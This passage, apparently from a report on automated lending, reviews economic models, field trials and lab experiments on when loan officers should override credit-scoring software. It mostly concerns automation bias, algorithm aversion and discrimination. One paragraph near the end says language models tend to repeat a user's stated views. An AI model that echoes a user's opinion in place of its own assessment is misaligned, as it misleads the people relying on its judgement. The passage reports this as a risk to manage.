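If the AI has the final say, her work matters only in the 40 per cent of cases where the AI finds nothing. She then works hard enough to learn about the choices 40 per cent of the time, and the firm can expect 60 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 80, or 72.8. If she has the final say, she can also replace the AI's choice with her own, so she works harder and learns about the choices 70 per cent of the time. The firm can then expect 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 60, or 74, which is slightly more even though it does not fully share her preferences.

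If her favourite choice is worth only 70 to the firm, the firm now does better with the AI in charge, expecting 71.2 rather than the 67 it can expect with the officer in charge. In the model, giving staff authority works better when their interests are close to the firm's and their effort matters, which weakens the case for giving it to an officer paid by volume.

A better AI can even leave the firm worse off. In the earlier example of the officer whose favourite is worth 80, if the AI is in charge and finds the best choice 20 per cent of the time, the firm gets 71.2. If the AI finds it 40 per cent of the time, the firm gets only 68.8, because the officer works less. Athey and her colleagues describe this as the risk that people "fall asleep at the wheel". They conclude that a firm may prefer a less reliable AI, or one biased towards choices its staff dislike, to keep them working. A perfect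 AI removes the problem, because the firm no longer needs staff effort.

Their basic model leaves out the danger that a lender's AI will give a wrong answer without the loan officer knowing, which is important in lending. The AI in their model either finds the right choice or returns nothing, so the officer's work is useful exactly when the AI returns nothing. A credit model scores every file, including the ones it gets wrong, so the officer has to work out which scores to doubt.

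### Responsibility without authority

An officer who can tell good borrowers from bad ones may still never override the model. Woods (1985), in *Cognitive Technologies*, considered a computer consultant whose solutions the user can only accept or reject. The user remains responsible for the outcome and can in theory overrule the machine, but if the consequences of a mistaken override would be too severe for her, she will accept its answers whatever the circumstances. Otherwise she may look for reasons to call the machine unreliable and reject everything. Woods called this a double bind of responsibility and authority.

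In the lending example, if the officer approves 100 refused applicants, all from the safer half, the lender can expect to earn £12,000. About six of them will default, and each of those loans will be recorded as her decision. If she lets the refusals stand, no default will be traced to her, and nobody can prove that a particular applicant would have repaid. Letting them stand is therefore safest for her unless her managers judge her overrides as a group.

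Woods also asked how people would keep the expertise they need to recognise a bad answer. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, had already raised this problem for industrial plants, where designers automated normal operation and left operators responsible for abnormal conditions. An operator who mostly monitors the plant gets little practice at running it, but has to take over when running it is most difficult. The operator's contribution may become more crucial as the system becomes more advanced. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, define irony in Bainbridge's sense as a solution that makes a problem larger.

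In a bank, the loss of skill would take longer to show. Underwriters who learned the work before automation can judge a file without a score, but their successors may never have done so. A bank could have staff decide some files before they see the model's answer, which would keep them in practice and produce a record of how well they judge. This would use up some of the labour that automation was meant to save.

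When something goes wrong, the person nearest the machine may take the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied several high-profile accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage of them. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame and so protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. An officer who signs a refusal she could not change could easily be blamed in this way if the refusal turns out to be discriminatory. Elish studied accidents, however, so her evidence does not show how often banks treat their staff this way.

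One reply is that the firm can be responsible. It chose the model, set the cutoff and keeps the profits, and it can compensate an applicant or change the rule. The officer can do none of these things. If the firm answers for the refusal, the officer who signs it is in the same position as the clerk who posts it. The firm then has both authority and responsibility, which Woods says usually go together when people refer a problem to a human specialist.

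The reply addresses the unfairness that Elish describes, provided the firm does not discipline the officer for a decision it made. It does not solve Bainbridge's problem, because staff lose their skill whoever is to blame. A firm acts through people, so a manager or committee still needs the authority to change the model and enough information about its mistakes to know when to do so. Otherwise the firm is responsible for a system that nobody in it controls, as the officer was before.

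### Matching the person's role to the decision

Several writers propose that the human role should depend on the features of the decision. *Automated decision-making* recommends leaving people out of quick, standardised and frequent decisions in a well-defined context where a mistake does little harm. It recommends involving people in complex and uncertain decisions that raise ethical issues, and having people make the decisions that require high transparency.

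*Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* places decisions on a grid by how serious and hard to reverse they are, and by how well the firm can independently verify the output. Software may act within limits if a decision is minor, reversible and easy to verify. If a decision is serious and hard to reverse but verification is strong, software may recommend but a person must sign. If verification is weak, people keep the authority to decide.

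Ordinary financial decisions show where these proposals become unclear:

| Decision | *Automated decision-making* | Grid in *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a credit card | Software, because it is quick and standard; a person, if the applicant needs a transparent reason | Software, if the bank can verify refusals |
| Refuse a mortgage | A person takes part | A person decides or signs, depending on verification |
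| Route a large share order | Software, because of the speed; a person, because of the possible loss | A person signs, but there is no time to |

How serious a credit card refusal is depends on whose loss counts. It costs the bank almost nothing, but it may matter a great deal to an applicant with no other source of credit. It also depends on whether we are judging one refusal, which may be minor and easy to reverse, or the cutoff behind hundreds of thousands of refusals, which is serious and hard to reverse if badly chosen. The bank could sensibly let software apply the cutoff and give people a large part in setting it.

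Refusals of any kind are hard to verify. A bank can confirm that the software read the payslip correctly and applied the rule, but not that the applicant would have defaulted. Under the grid, software can refuse credit cards on its own if checking the procedure is enough, but not if the bank has to check the prediction.

The grid also puts seriousness and reversibility on the same side, although serious decisions are not always harder to reverse. A bank can undo a freeze on a company's account in minutes, serious as the freeze is, while a fund usually cannot undo even a small share trade. For decisions like the account freeze, Aghion and Tirole's contingent delegation may fit better. The subordinate acts without prior approval, and the boss can reverse the action afterwards at a cost, so she steps in only when the mistake is large. A bank could let software freeze the account and have an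 employee on call to release it. Order routing cannot be reversed in time, so people have to set the limits before the software starts.

Neither proposal addresses whether the person knows anything the model does not. An officer who sees only a score is no better at spotting a mistake when the stakes are high.

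## Field experiments: automated lending against human lenders

An American car-finance company randomly assigned loan applications to its underwriters or to software that replaced them, and the software's loans earned more and defaulted less often. In another randomised trial, companies that sell goods on credit had fewer late payments after they got an easy way to adjust a model's recommendations. The first result favours removing people from the decision and the second favours giving them more say, but they can both be right. The car lender's underwriters had reasons to lend too cheaply, while the companies in the second trial kept a good model and changed its recommendations where they thought they knew better.

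### How the car lender ran its trial

Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, studied a lender that buys subprime car loans (loans to people with poor credit records). A customer agrees a price with a dealer, who sends her credit application to several lenders at once. Each lender decides whether to bid for the loan and at what interest rate. The dealer takes the bid that pays the dealer most among those the customer will accept. An early draft, *Human vs. Machine* (2020), gives the number of rival lenders as three to ten.

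Underwriters earn a commission on each loan they win, and offering a lower rate makes them more likely to win it. Indarte (2021), in comments on *Rise of the Machines*, gives the average commission as $41 a contract. The lender also paid underwriters each quarter according to how their loans performed, which should have made them more careful. But bad car loans take a long time to become apparent. In one group of about 12,000 of the lender's loans, 3.5 per cent defaulted within a year and 21.3 per cent within three years.

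The underwriters and the software also used different tools. The underwriters had guidelines from the lender for sorting borrowers into risk tiers, each with its own interest rate. The software put facts such as credit score and income into an equation whose weights came from a regression, a statistical fit to past loans. It was closer to the formulas that Dawes defended in the 1970s than to a language model. The trial therefore compared two complete ways of underwriting, and part of any difference in results may come from the coarse tiers rather than the people who used them.

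From about the start of 2013, each application had an even chance of going to the software or to a person. The software approved, refused and priced applications on its own. In slides from 2021, Jansen and colleagues report that about 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships led to 140,000 loans. Borrowers and dealers did not know about the trial. The lender sent more applications to the software towards the end, as managers came to trust it. The researchers compared loans made in the same month, so this shift should not distort the results.

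### Profit, defaults and interest rates

The researchers measured profit as a share of what the lender paid for a loan. They added up the borrower's payments and anything the lender recovered after a default, converted these to their value on the day of purchase, and subtracted the purchase price. If the lender pays $16,000 for a loan and the payments are worth $20,000, the profit is 25 per cent.

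The published paper reports 10.2 per cent higher profit and 6.8 per cent lower default for the software. Those are relative changes, and the differences in percentage points are smaller:

| Outcome | Underwriters' loans | Software's loans | Difference in points | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 26.4% | 29.1% | +2.7 | +10.2% |
| Default | 23.5% | 21.9% | −1.6 | −6.8% |
| Interest rate | 18.7% | 19.1% | +0.4 | +2.4% |

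About 235 of every 1,000 loans that people underwrote defaulted, compared with about 219 of every 1,000 that the software underwrote. That is a meaningful improvement for a lender, but more than a fifth of the software's loans still defaulted.

Some of the extra profit came from charging borrowers more. On the average loan of about $17,800 over 69 months, the software's higher rate costs the borrower a little over $4 a month, or about $300 in total. The lender's extra profit on the same loan is about $480, so higher rates can explain at most about three fifths of it, and less once early repayment and defaults reduce the interest collected. The rest must come from choosing better loans or paying less for them. The profit figure also excludes underwriting costs, so the saved commissions would add to the software's lead.

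About 41 per cent of the loans were still running when the data ended in July 2019, so the researchers had to estimate what these would earn. They trained a model on more than 15 years of the lender's earlier loans to predict when borrowers would default and how much the lender would recover. The model was only moderately accurate. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who did not, it rated the defaulter as riskier about 71 per cent of the time. Like the underwriting software, it also relied on recorded facts, so it might overrate the kind of loan that the software favoured.

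Using estimated profits makes little difference to the result. Almost 19,000 loans had reached the end of their original term, so their profit did not have to be estimated, and the software's lead on them was 2.5 points. When Jansen and colleagues compare loans with similar terms, borrowers and cars in the published supplement, the profit gap is 2.4 points and the default gap is 2.1 points.

### The software's lead on difficult loans

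Several of the proposals for dividing work between people and machines would send complex cases to a person. At this lender, such cases were where people fell furthest behind. The supplement splits borrowers into thirds by credit score and by debt-to-income ratio, which compares what they owe with what they earn. The table gives the software's lead in profit, in percentage points:

| | High debt | Medium debt | Low debt |
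|---|---|---|---|
| Low credit score | 5.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Medium credit score | 3.5 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| High credit score | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

The software's lead was about twice as large for the riskiest borrowers as for the safest. But risky loans are not necessarily complex, since an applicant who is almost certain to default is easy to judge. The researchers therefore measured a loan's complexity by the expected error of a model, trained on older loans, in predicting the outcome of that kind of loan. When they considered complexity and default risk together, the software's lead grew with complexity but not detectably with risk.

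Jansen and his colleagues take this as evidence that people have a limited capacity to weigh many facts at once. The lender's pricing fits that explanation. After allowing for the recorded features of the loan, borrower and car, the underwriters' interest rates varied slightly more than the software's. If the extra variation had reflected useful soft information, it should have raised the underwriters' profits, but their loans earned less than the software's.

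Dealers sometimes gave underwriters soft information that helped a borrower's case. But a dealer wants to sell the car, so what he passes on is likely to be favourable, and the underwriters had no comparable source of unfavourable information. This makes the comparison a much weaker test of human judgement than one in which the loan officer knows the borrower personally.

Indarte points out that complex loans might also be easier to manipulate. An underwriter who wants to win an auction can more easily justify a low rate when the facts in a file conflict. In that case, the widening gap would partly reflect underwriters' incentives rather than their ability. Indarte suggests checking whether the signs of manipulation are stronger among complex loans.

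### Crowding at the 125 per cent limit

The clearest evidence about incentives comes from a limit on the loan-to-value ratio, which is the loan as a percentage of the car's value. Above 125 per cent, or $12,500 for a car worth $10,000, the lender's rules required an exception and a higher interest rate for high-risk borrowers. An underwriter could therefore bid more competitively for a risky borrower at 125 per cent than at 126.

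An unusually large number of the underwriters' loans were right at the limit. These borrowers had lower credit scores, more debt and more past bankruptcies than the underwriters' borrowers at slightly different ratios. The supplement gives three-year default rates for loans with ratios between 122.5 and 127.5 per cent. Just inside the limit, from 124.5 to 125 per cent, the default rate was about 9 percentage points lower for the software's loans than for the underwriters'. Elsewhere in the range it was about 1 point lower, a difference small enough to be chance. There was no similar gap in defaults within the first year, so a manager who reviewed the underwriters' loans after 12 months would not have seen the problem.

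The underwriters also charged lower rates. Between 124 and 126 per cent, their rates were about 0.17 points lower than the software's for loans above the limit and 0.44 points lower for loans at or under it. In the 2021 slides, the software's profit was 7.5 points higher than the underwriters' just inside the limit and 2.3 points higher on the loans around it.

An underwriter could have brought a loan under the limit by overstating the car's value. The researchers checked for this by predicting each car's value from its age, mileage, make and other features, and found no sign that underwriters inflated values at the limit. The crowding seems to have come from which loans underwriters made and how large they made them.

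Some of this may therefore have an innocent explanation. An underwriter who cuts a customer's request from 130 per cent to 125 has followed the rule. Customers who ask for that much are probably riskier, so even honest cuts would leave risky borrowers concentrated at the limit. Under the lender's own guidelines, she would then charge them the lower rate. A lender with this problem could smooth out the jump in its pricing rules before replacing its staff.

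Crowding at the limit also directly explains little of the overall result. Loans between 122.5 and 127.5 per cent made up about an eighth of the total, so even if all of them had the additional gap of 5.2 points, they would contribute only about 0.65 of the 2.7 points. The limit matters mostly as evidence of a motive that could have lowered underwriters' rates on every loan they bid for.

### Applicants the data leave out

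Fewer than one application in 14 became a loan. The lender refused some applications and lost others at auction, and the researchers had no data on the ones it refused. They therefore could not check that the two groups of applicants were initially alike, a weakness Indarte noted. They also could not tell whether the software refused people who would have repaid. The software and the underwriters made roughly equal numbers of loans, so the software did not raise its average profit simply by lending to far fewer people.

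The supplement includes a limited check on who received the loans. Neither the share of loans that came from the software nor its profit lead clearly varied with the proportion of Black, Asian or Hispanic workers in the dealership's postcode. Postcodes are a poor guide to individual applicants, though, and a lender can treat two people in the same postcode differently.

The trial also covers a single lender in calm conditions, and its data end before the pandemic, which reversed the ranking in some lending records. Subprime car loans are unusual because borrowers need the car to get to work and will try hard to keep up the payments. Indarte suggests that higher rates may therefore cause fewer extra defaults on car loans than on other loans, and asks whether software would do worse in small business lending, where soft information matters more. She also asks what would happen if every lender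 adopted the software. The extra profit might not last, because rivals with the same software could compete it away.

### A slider for the machine's recommendation

Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) tested the opposite change in *Machine plus man*. Their lenders were trade creditors, companies that deliver goods to business customers and let them pay later. These companies bought credit scores from the platform Credit2B, whose neural network estimated how likely each customer was to pay on time. The platform used the score to calculate a recommended credit line, the most the lender should let that customer owe.

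The researchers added a slider to the screen that let the supplier's staff raise or lower the recommended credit line. The platform told staff to adjust it if they had private information about the customer. At the end of November 2018, the researchers gave the slider to a random half of 428 companies, which had close to 500,000 customers in total, and followed both groups until February 2019. None of the companies knew it was in an experiment.

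The companies without a slider could also override the model. Before the trial, the average gap between what a customer owed and the recommended credit line was about 51 per cent of that line. Some firms made staff follow the recommendation strictly, while others allowed small changes or required a senior manager's approval. Many also needed a Credit2B report to document each credit decision. The slider changed the recommendation on the report, so staff could use their own judgement and still have the right paperwork. The trial therefore tested the effect of making overrides easier, not of first allowing them.

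In their 2019 working paper, Costello and colleagues report that staff used the slider, and that the average gap between lending and recommendation grew by about 18 percentage points more with it than in the comparison group. Total credit did not change detectably, but the companies redistributed it through many small cuts and fewer, larger increases.

Late payment then fell by 13 per cent more in the slider group, and fewer debts went to collection agencies. The customers' credit scores from Experian, a separate credit bureau, rose by 2 to 3 points more on a scale of 0 to 100. "Default" is a much less serious event here than in the car trial, because it covers bills that become 1 to 30 days late. The follow-up lasted only two months, so the researchers could not measure whether the companies eventually lost less money.

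The gains came almost entirely from private firms with no social media accounts. For listed firms, and for private firms with an online presence, the slider made no detectable difference to payments. The researchers suggest that the model could already learn enough about those customers from public sources. They did not preregister the group comparisons, which raises the risk that the pattern is due to chance. A separate algorithm that searched for the groups most affected by the slider also picked out private firms with little social media, but it used how far staff departed from the model as its outcome, not whether customers paid.

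Orders from customers rose by 68 per cent more in the slider group. The rise may have been larger in that group, but a difference of this size is hard to believe, because it was measured over a few months in which the companies did not lend more in total, and the order data rest partly on customers' projections.

The researchers could not see how the companies paid their credit staff or whether staff began to monitor customers more closely. They asked some companies about staffing and incentives, but only seven replied, and none reported changes. Costello sat on the platform's advisory board, which the paper discloses.

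### Scores in committees and newer trials

A lender can also leave the decision with people and change only what they see. Paravisini and Schoar did this in a randomised trial of scores in credit committees, where several bank employees decide on a loan together. Costello and her colleagues cite the trial, published as a working paper in 2013, to support the point that loan officers' own interests can lead to worse lending. Its title, *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, suggests a possibility that the other two trials do not isolate. A score adds information, but it also lets managers check a committee's decision against it. Committee members might then study a file harder even when the score adds nothing new. If so, a comparison of people with software would understate what people can do when they have a score.

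A more recent field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, published as *The Power of Disagreement*, tested how loan officers use an AI's recommendations. According to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate the recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically. In some cases, disagreement led to better results for both lenders and borrowers. The experiment bears directly on automation bias because the officers made better decisions as they became more willing to question the AI.

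In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested whether human involvement in investment advice benefits customers. Working with a large European savings bank, they compared advice produced by AI alone with advice produced by AI and human advisers together. Unlike a trial of lending, a trial of advice also has to measure whether customers follow it. A refused applicant gets no loan whatever she thinks of the decision, but a customer can ignore good advice if she does not trust its source.

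### Why the results are compatible

A person can be a worse underwriter than a model and still improve the model's decisions. Suppose a model gets 150 of 1,000 applications wrong, and an officer deciding them all alone gets 180 wrong. A trial like the car lender's would favour the model. But suppose the officer also knows facts that reveal 40 of the model's mistakes. If she overrides the model only in those cases, errors fall to 110, though a commission on each loan could tempt her into enough bad overrides to cancel the gain. Neither trial therefore settles how much discretion to allow.

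The people in the two trials also had different information. The car lender's underwriters judged strangers from an application form and a dealer's comments. Suppliers deal with their customers repeatedly and may visit their premises, see their order forecasts and hear why a payment is late. This helps explain why software did best on the car lender's complex loans, while people helped most with the suppliers' most obscure customers. A complex car loan can have many recorded facts that are hard to combine, a task that suits a formula. A small private firm with no public accounts may have few recorded facts, and the supplier can fill in some of what is missing.

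Lending records from a company that makes small business loans support the same conclusion. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied loan officers who decide after seeing an AI's recommendation. The officers added more to profit when they used more soft information, and less when their interests conflicted with the lender's. The study was not randomised, so the loans on which officers used soft information may have differed in other ways.

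Competition had a similar effect in both trials. The car lender's underwriters bid low to win auctions. In the 2019 working paper on the slider, companies departed further from the model for customers who had many other suppliers, and those customers' payments and credit scores got worse. Whether taking the extra risk was a mistake depends on what the lender sells. A supplier that accepts some late payments may gain profitable orders for its goods, while a company that only buys car loans can make up for the risk only through the loan itself. A model trained only to predict late payment would not account for the supplier's profit from those orders.

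Neither trial tested underwriters who see the software's estimate, may change it, and earn nothing extra for winning the loan, which is the arrangement a car lender would now most want to know about. Indarte asked in her comments on the car study how much underwriters should be allowed to override the software. A lender could find out by randomly assigning applications to three groups: software alone, software with overrides under the existing commission, and software with overrides under pay that depends only on how loans perform. The results would take about three years, because at the lender in the car study the worst of the human loans looked no different from the software's after one year.

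## Controlled experiments on people who check a machine's decisions

In a European Commission experiment, bank and personnel staff followed an AI's strongest recommendations only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The staff made the decisions, so the AI was not a directive device. But putting people in charge did little good, since they chose no better than colleagues without the AI and followed discriminatory advice as readily as fair advice.

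### Bankers with fair and discriminatory advice

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house research service. The researchers recruited 1,411 professionals in Germany and Italy in the summer of 2023, half from banking and half from human resources. Of the 705 in banking, 42 per cent had more than five years' experience.

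The researchers compared 460 people who decided alone, 474 who saw advice from a "fair" AI, and 477 who saw advice from a "generic" AI that could discriminate. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), a conference paper on the same experiment, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues explain that they drew participants at random from panels of professionals. The near-equal group sizes suggest that the researchers also assigned participants to groups at random, but they do not state this outright in the paper.

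The borrowers were 528 members of the public in an artificial lending task. The researchers lent each of them 100 units, worth €4.30, and tripled the amount. Each borrower then chose how much of the 300 units to send back. Each banker saw 12 pairs of these borrowers and picked one from each pair, knowing their gender, age, nationality, education, income and score on a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The banker was paid the amount that one of the chosen borrowers had sent back. The human resources staff made similar choices about whom to hire for a task of adding numbers.

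Both AIs graded the applicants on these facts. The generic AI used gender and nationality, which the fair AI left out, and gave men and Germans higher grades. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

These were the average repayments in the banking half, in units for each 100 lent:

| Advice | Borrowers the bankers chose | Borrowers the AI recommended |
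|---|---|---|
| None | 109.1 | – |
| Fair AI | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Generic AI | 109.8 | 119.8 |

The average borrower sent back 108 units, so bankers working alone did about as well as if they had chosen at random. Bankers with the generic AI could have earned 10 more units by following it. The advantage would probably be smaller with new borrowers, because the researchers built the AIs from data on the same 528 people and kept no separate group for a final test. They acknowledge that this may make the models look more reliable than they are.

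A person could reach the 55 per cent figure by following the AI in one pair out of ten and choosing at random in the other nine. Even that may overstate the AI's influence, because people without an AI also preferred applicants with good interview scores and more education, so they would have agreed with some of its recommendations anyway.

### Discrimination without obedience

An AI that only weakly influences staff can still change who gets a loan if it always favours the same group. Suppose staff see 1,000 pairs of equally good applicants, one German and one Italian in each pair, and would normally choose each nationality half the time. If the AI always favours the German and changes 5 per cent of the choices, 50 loans move from Italians to Germans.

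Something like this happened in the experiment. Despite the warning, participants with the generic AI chose Italians less often than participants without an AI. The result for gender is less clear. Without an AI, participants as a whole favoured women, and the fair AI removed that preference. The conference paper reports that the generic AI led participants to discriminate against women instead, but in the full report's detailed results, the reversal is clear only among male participants. These results combine bankers with human resources staff, and bankers working without an AI had no detectable preference for either gender or nationality.

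The fair AI did not stop German participants from favouring Germans. Gaudeul and her colleagues also considered whether a fair AI might make discrimination easier, since a prejudiced user could take its score as a neutral baseline and adjust it precisely. They found no sign of this. People's stated preferences influenced their choices about equally with and without an AI.

The Commission's summaries emphasise different parts of the result. The EU Policy Lab (2024), the unit that ran the study, wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". The EU Policy Lab (2025) wrote that they were just as likely to follow the advice whether or not the AI had been programmed for fairness. Both statements fit the data, but someone who reads only the 2025 summary could easily conclude that overseers usually did what the AI advised.

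### How participants explained their overrides

Thirteen participants gave interviews afterwards. They thought they were better than an AI at judging individual cases, and they doubted that it could assess soft qualities such as how an interview had gone. When their view of fairness conflicted with their employer's interests, they put the employer first. They wanted to know how earlier decisions had turned out and asked for clearer guidance on when to override it.

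The interviewees' confidence about individual cases does not justify overriding the AI in the experiment. They had no soft information there, because they saw only a few recorded facts and the generic AI used all of them, as in Meehl's comparison of specialists with formulas. They may have been thinking of their ordinary work, where they can telephone an applicant or ask for another document.

They may also have misjudged how much they relied on the AI. Across the whole experiment, the reliance people reported had no detectable relation to how often they had followed the AI. To find out whether its underwriters are scrutinising a model, a bank therefore has to compare their decisions with the model's output rather than ask them.

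### Lay people predicting loan defaults

An earlier experiment used real loans but members of the public. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, recruited 732 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Each person looked at 40 loans made in 2015 through the company Lending Club and estimated the chance that each borrower would default, in steps of 10 percentage points. Some saw only seven facts about each loan, while others also saw a statistical model's estimate based on the same facts.

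Green and Chen scored each answer as 1 minus the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, so a higher score is better. Someone who put the risk at 30 per cent for a borrower who repaid would score 1 − 0.3², or 0.91. People working alone averaged 0.757, people who saw the model's estimate averaged 0.802, and the model itself averaged 0.823. Seeing the estimate closed about two thirds of the gap between people working alone and the model, but no group beat the model on average. Groups that more often copied the model's answer exactly tended to score higher.

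Of the 300 loans in the experiment, 26 per cent defaulted. A person who ignored every detail and answered 30 per cent each time would have scored about 0.806, better than the average score of people who saw the model's estimate. Much of the model's benefit may have come from people learning roughly how common default is, rather than getting better at telling one borrower from another.

Participants were also poor judges of accuracy. Those who rated their own predictions or the model's more highly were not more likely to be right in any group, and in some groups the more confident people did worse. Accuracy was hard to judge, though, because most participants never learned which borrowers had defaulted. Each participant also saw the same model on a different random set of 40 loans, so luck probably accounted for much of the variation in its accuracy. Bank staff are in a similar position when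 they judge a model on loans that will take years to go bad.

The loan records did not include race or gender, so the lending half of the experiment could not test whether people changed the disparities in the model's predictions. Green and Chen tested this in the other half, where 1,156 people predicted whether criminal defendants would miss their trial or be arrested again before it. When the model's estimate was higher than people's usual guess, participants who saw it moved about 50 per cent of the way towards it for Black defendants but 12 per cent for white defendants, although the model did not use race. A lender could have the same problem if its staff took a bad score more seriously for some applicants than for others, but the experiment does not show that lending staff do this.

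### Better predictions and more refusals

A model can also change how much risk people are willing to accept. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), Green and Chen asked 2,140 lay people to make simulated decisions about criminal defendants or government loans for home improvements. A government lender has to weigh the risk of default against the aim of helping people on low incomes, so even the most accurate prediction is not enough to decide whether to lend.

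The researchers separated people's estimates of risk from the decisions they based on those estimates. If a model's score affected only people's predictions, two people who both thought an applicant had a 20 per cent chance of default would be equally likely to refuse, even if only one of them had seen the score. In the experiment, people who had seen the model's scores were more likely to refuse at every level of perceived risk. Their predictions were more accurate, but they gave out 8.3 per cent less aid.

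For a commercial lender, this would be like lowering the cutoff without telling anyone. The lender in the earlier example breaks even when 10 per cent of borrowers default, so a loan with a 9 per cent risk earns it £30 on average. An officer who sees "9 per cent" on a screen, becomes nervous and refuses the loan gives up that profit. Because the model only supplied an estimate, her refusal is not an override, and a log of overrides would not show the change.

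### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the tendency to discount a machine's advice even when following it would produce better results. The bankers in the Commission's experiment are a clear financial example, because they departed from advice that was better than their own judgement and earned less as a result. Gaudeul and her colleagues also concluded that they had found algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

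Automation bias is harder to demonstrate in lending. Testing for it means giving people evidence that the machine is wrong and seeing whether they follow it anyway. In the lending half of Green and Chen's 2019 experiment, four of the five groups that saw the model gave its worse predictions about as much weight as its better ones. But participants could not tell from the loan details which predictions were wrong, so this result does not demonstrate automation bias.

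The Commission's participants did have a warning, and those using the generic AI still moved towards its preference for Germans. But the borrowers it recommended repaid more, so a participant who cared only about her pay had no reason to resist its advice. Whether following it was a mistake depends on how much weight a lender should give to fairness. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a paper on European law, also finds that if people disagree about what the fair outcome would have been, it is hard to prove that a machine improperly influenced the person overseeing it. The paper concludes that expert testimony is the only workable proof for now.

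*Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (Solans, Beretta and colleagues, 2022) reports an investment game in which more than 400 online workers chose 25 squares to drill for oil on each of three maps. A program suggested where to drill. Some versions were less accurate than others, and some ignored the environmental cost of drilling in forest. Players could see the forest on the map and knew that the program was ignoring this cost.

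Players relied on the program roughly in proportion to its accuracy, and as a group showed neither automation bias nor algorithm aversion. In a survey afterwards, their stated willingness to accept the program varied less with its accuracy than their actual reliance had. The Commission's participants, by contrast, described their reliance in ways that did not match their choices at all.

The quality of the feedback probably explains much of the difference between the game and the lending experiments. A player saw how much oil a square held as soon as she drilled it, and neighbouring squares held similar amounts, so one bad suggestion helped her judge others nearby. People learn much less from the outcome of a single loan. If a borrower with an estimated 10 per cent risk defaults, the estimate may still have been right, because one in ten such borrowers is expected to default.

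In the conference paper, Gaudeul and colleagues report that participants followed the generic AI more often when its preferences matched their own. A loan officer can therefore seem to trust a model on some applicants but not others when she is consistently choosing the people she prefers.

Experience may also make people less willing to follow a machine. Solans and colleagues cite studies in which experienced decision makers relied more on their own reasoning. The bankers responded only a little to advice and the lay participants responded more, which fits that pattern, but the two groups also did different tasks. The bankers picked one applicant from each pair, while the lay participants could move their estimate part of the way towards the model's.

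### Remedies that researchers have measured

Green and Chen's 2019 experiment compared several ways of presenting the same model. The best results came from asking people for their own estimate before showing them the model's. In the lending half, these people's final answers scored an average of 0.813, against 0.802 for people who saw the model's estimate from the start. In the half about defendants, people moved 38 percentage points further towards the model's higher estimates for Black defendants than for white ones. Asking for their own estimate first reduced that gap to 7 points.

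Most of the improvement in the loan predictions appeared before people saw the model's estimate for the loan in front of them. Their initial estimates scored an average of 0.799, compared with 0.757 for people who never saw the model. They seem to have learned from its answers on earlier loans, and much of that learning came immediately after the first one. This is encouraging for a bank that has staff decide some files unaided to keep up their skills. However, 0.799 is slightly below the score for answering 30 per cent every time, so these people may have learned the usual level of risk without learning to recognise a risky borrower.

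**Explanations** did not detectably improve accuracy. One group saw which facts had raised or lowered the model's estimate. In the lending half, this was the only group that relied more on the model when its predictions were better, but in the half about defendants, people given the same kind of explanation relied on it less when its predictions were better. An explanation shows how the model reached its answer, but to see that the answer is wrong, a person still needs to know something the explanation leaves out, such as that an applicant has just changed jobs. The Commission's AIs also displayed a grade for each characteristic, and participants made little use of these grades.

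Immediate feedback made the loan predictions worse. People who learned after each loan whether the borrower had defaulted scored an average of 0.779, well below those who saw the model's estimate without feedback. After their first loan, they were 2.8 times as likely to predict no risk at all. They apparently began guessing the outcome instead of estimating its probability. A bank would do better to show an officer the results of 200 similar decisions together than to send her a message about each default.

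Green and Chen also tested a version that filled in the model's estimate as the default answer, which participants could change. They detected no difference in accuracy between this version and one that only displayed the estimate. This is mildly reassuring for a bank that already pre-fills its forms, but participants did not have to justify changing the answer.

HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports on a University of Washington experiment in which bias fell by 13 per cent when participants first took an implicit association test, which is designed to reveal unconscious preferences. This step may be worth testing in lending, although the reduction was modest and reviewing loan applications may differ from reviewing job candidates.

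Language models complicate the best of these remedies. *Determinants of LLM-Assisted Decision-Making* (Eigner and Händler, 2024), a review of research on how people use such models, lists the models' tendency to repeat the user's views as a risk. If an officer types "I think this business is too risky" and then asks for an assessment, the model may agree with her for that reason alone. She should record her judgement where the model cannot read it. The lending experiments used models that produced grades or percentages, so the results do not show how an officer would respond to a fluent written argument.

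### Pay and pressure

The experiments paid very little for good judgement. The 10 extra units that a banker could have earned by following the generic AI were worth about 43 cents. In Green and Chen's lending experiment, someone who predicted as well as the model would have earned a bonus about 13 cents larger than someone who predicted as well as the average unaided person. With so little money at stake, participants may have preferred to decide for themselves. Neither experiment varied how people were paid, so they do not show whether larger rewards for accuracy would have made people use the advice better.

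The bankers' training may also have helped them little. Every borrower in the Commission's experiment had three times the loan amount and chose how much to return, so the bankers were predicting generosity rather than ability to pay. They gave more weight to income than the human resources staff did, which makes sense in ordinary lending but not necessarily in this game.

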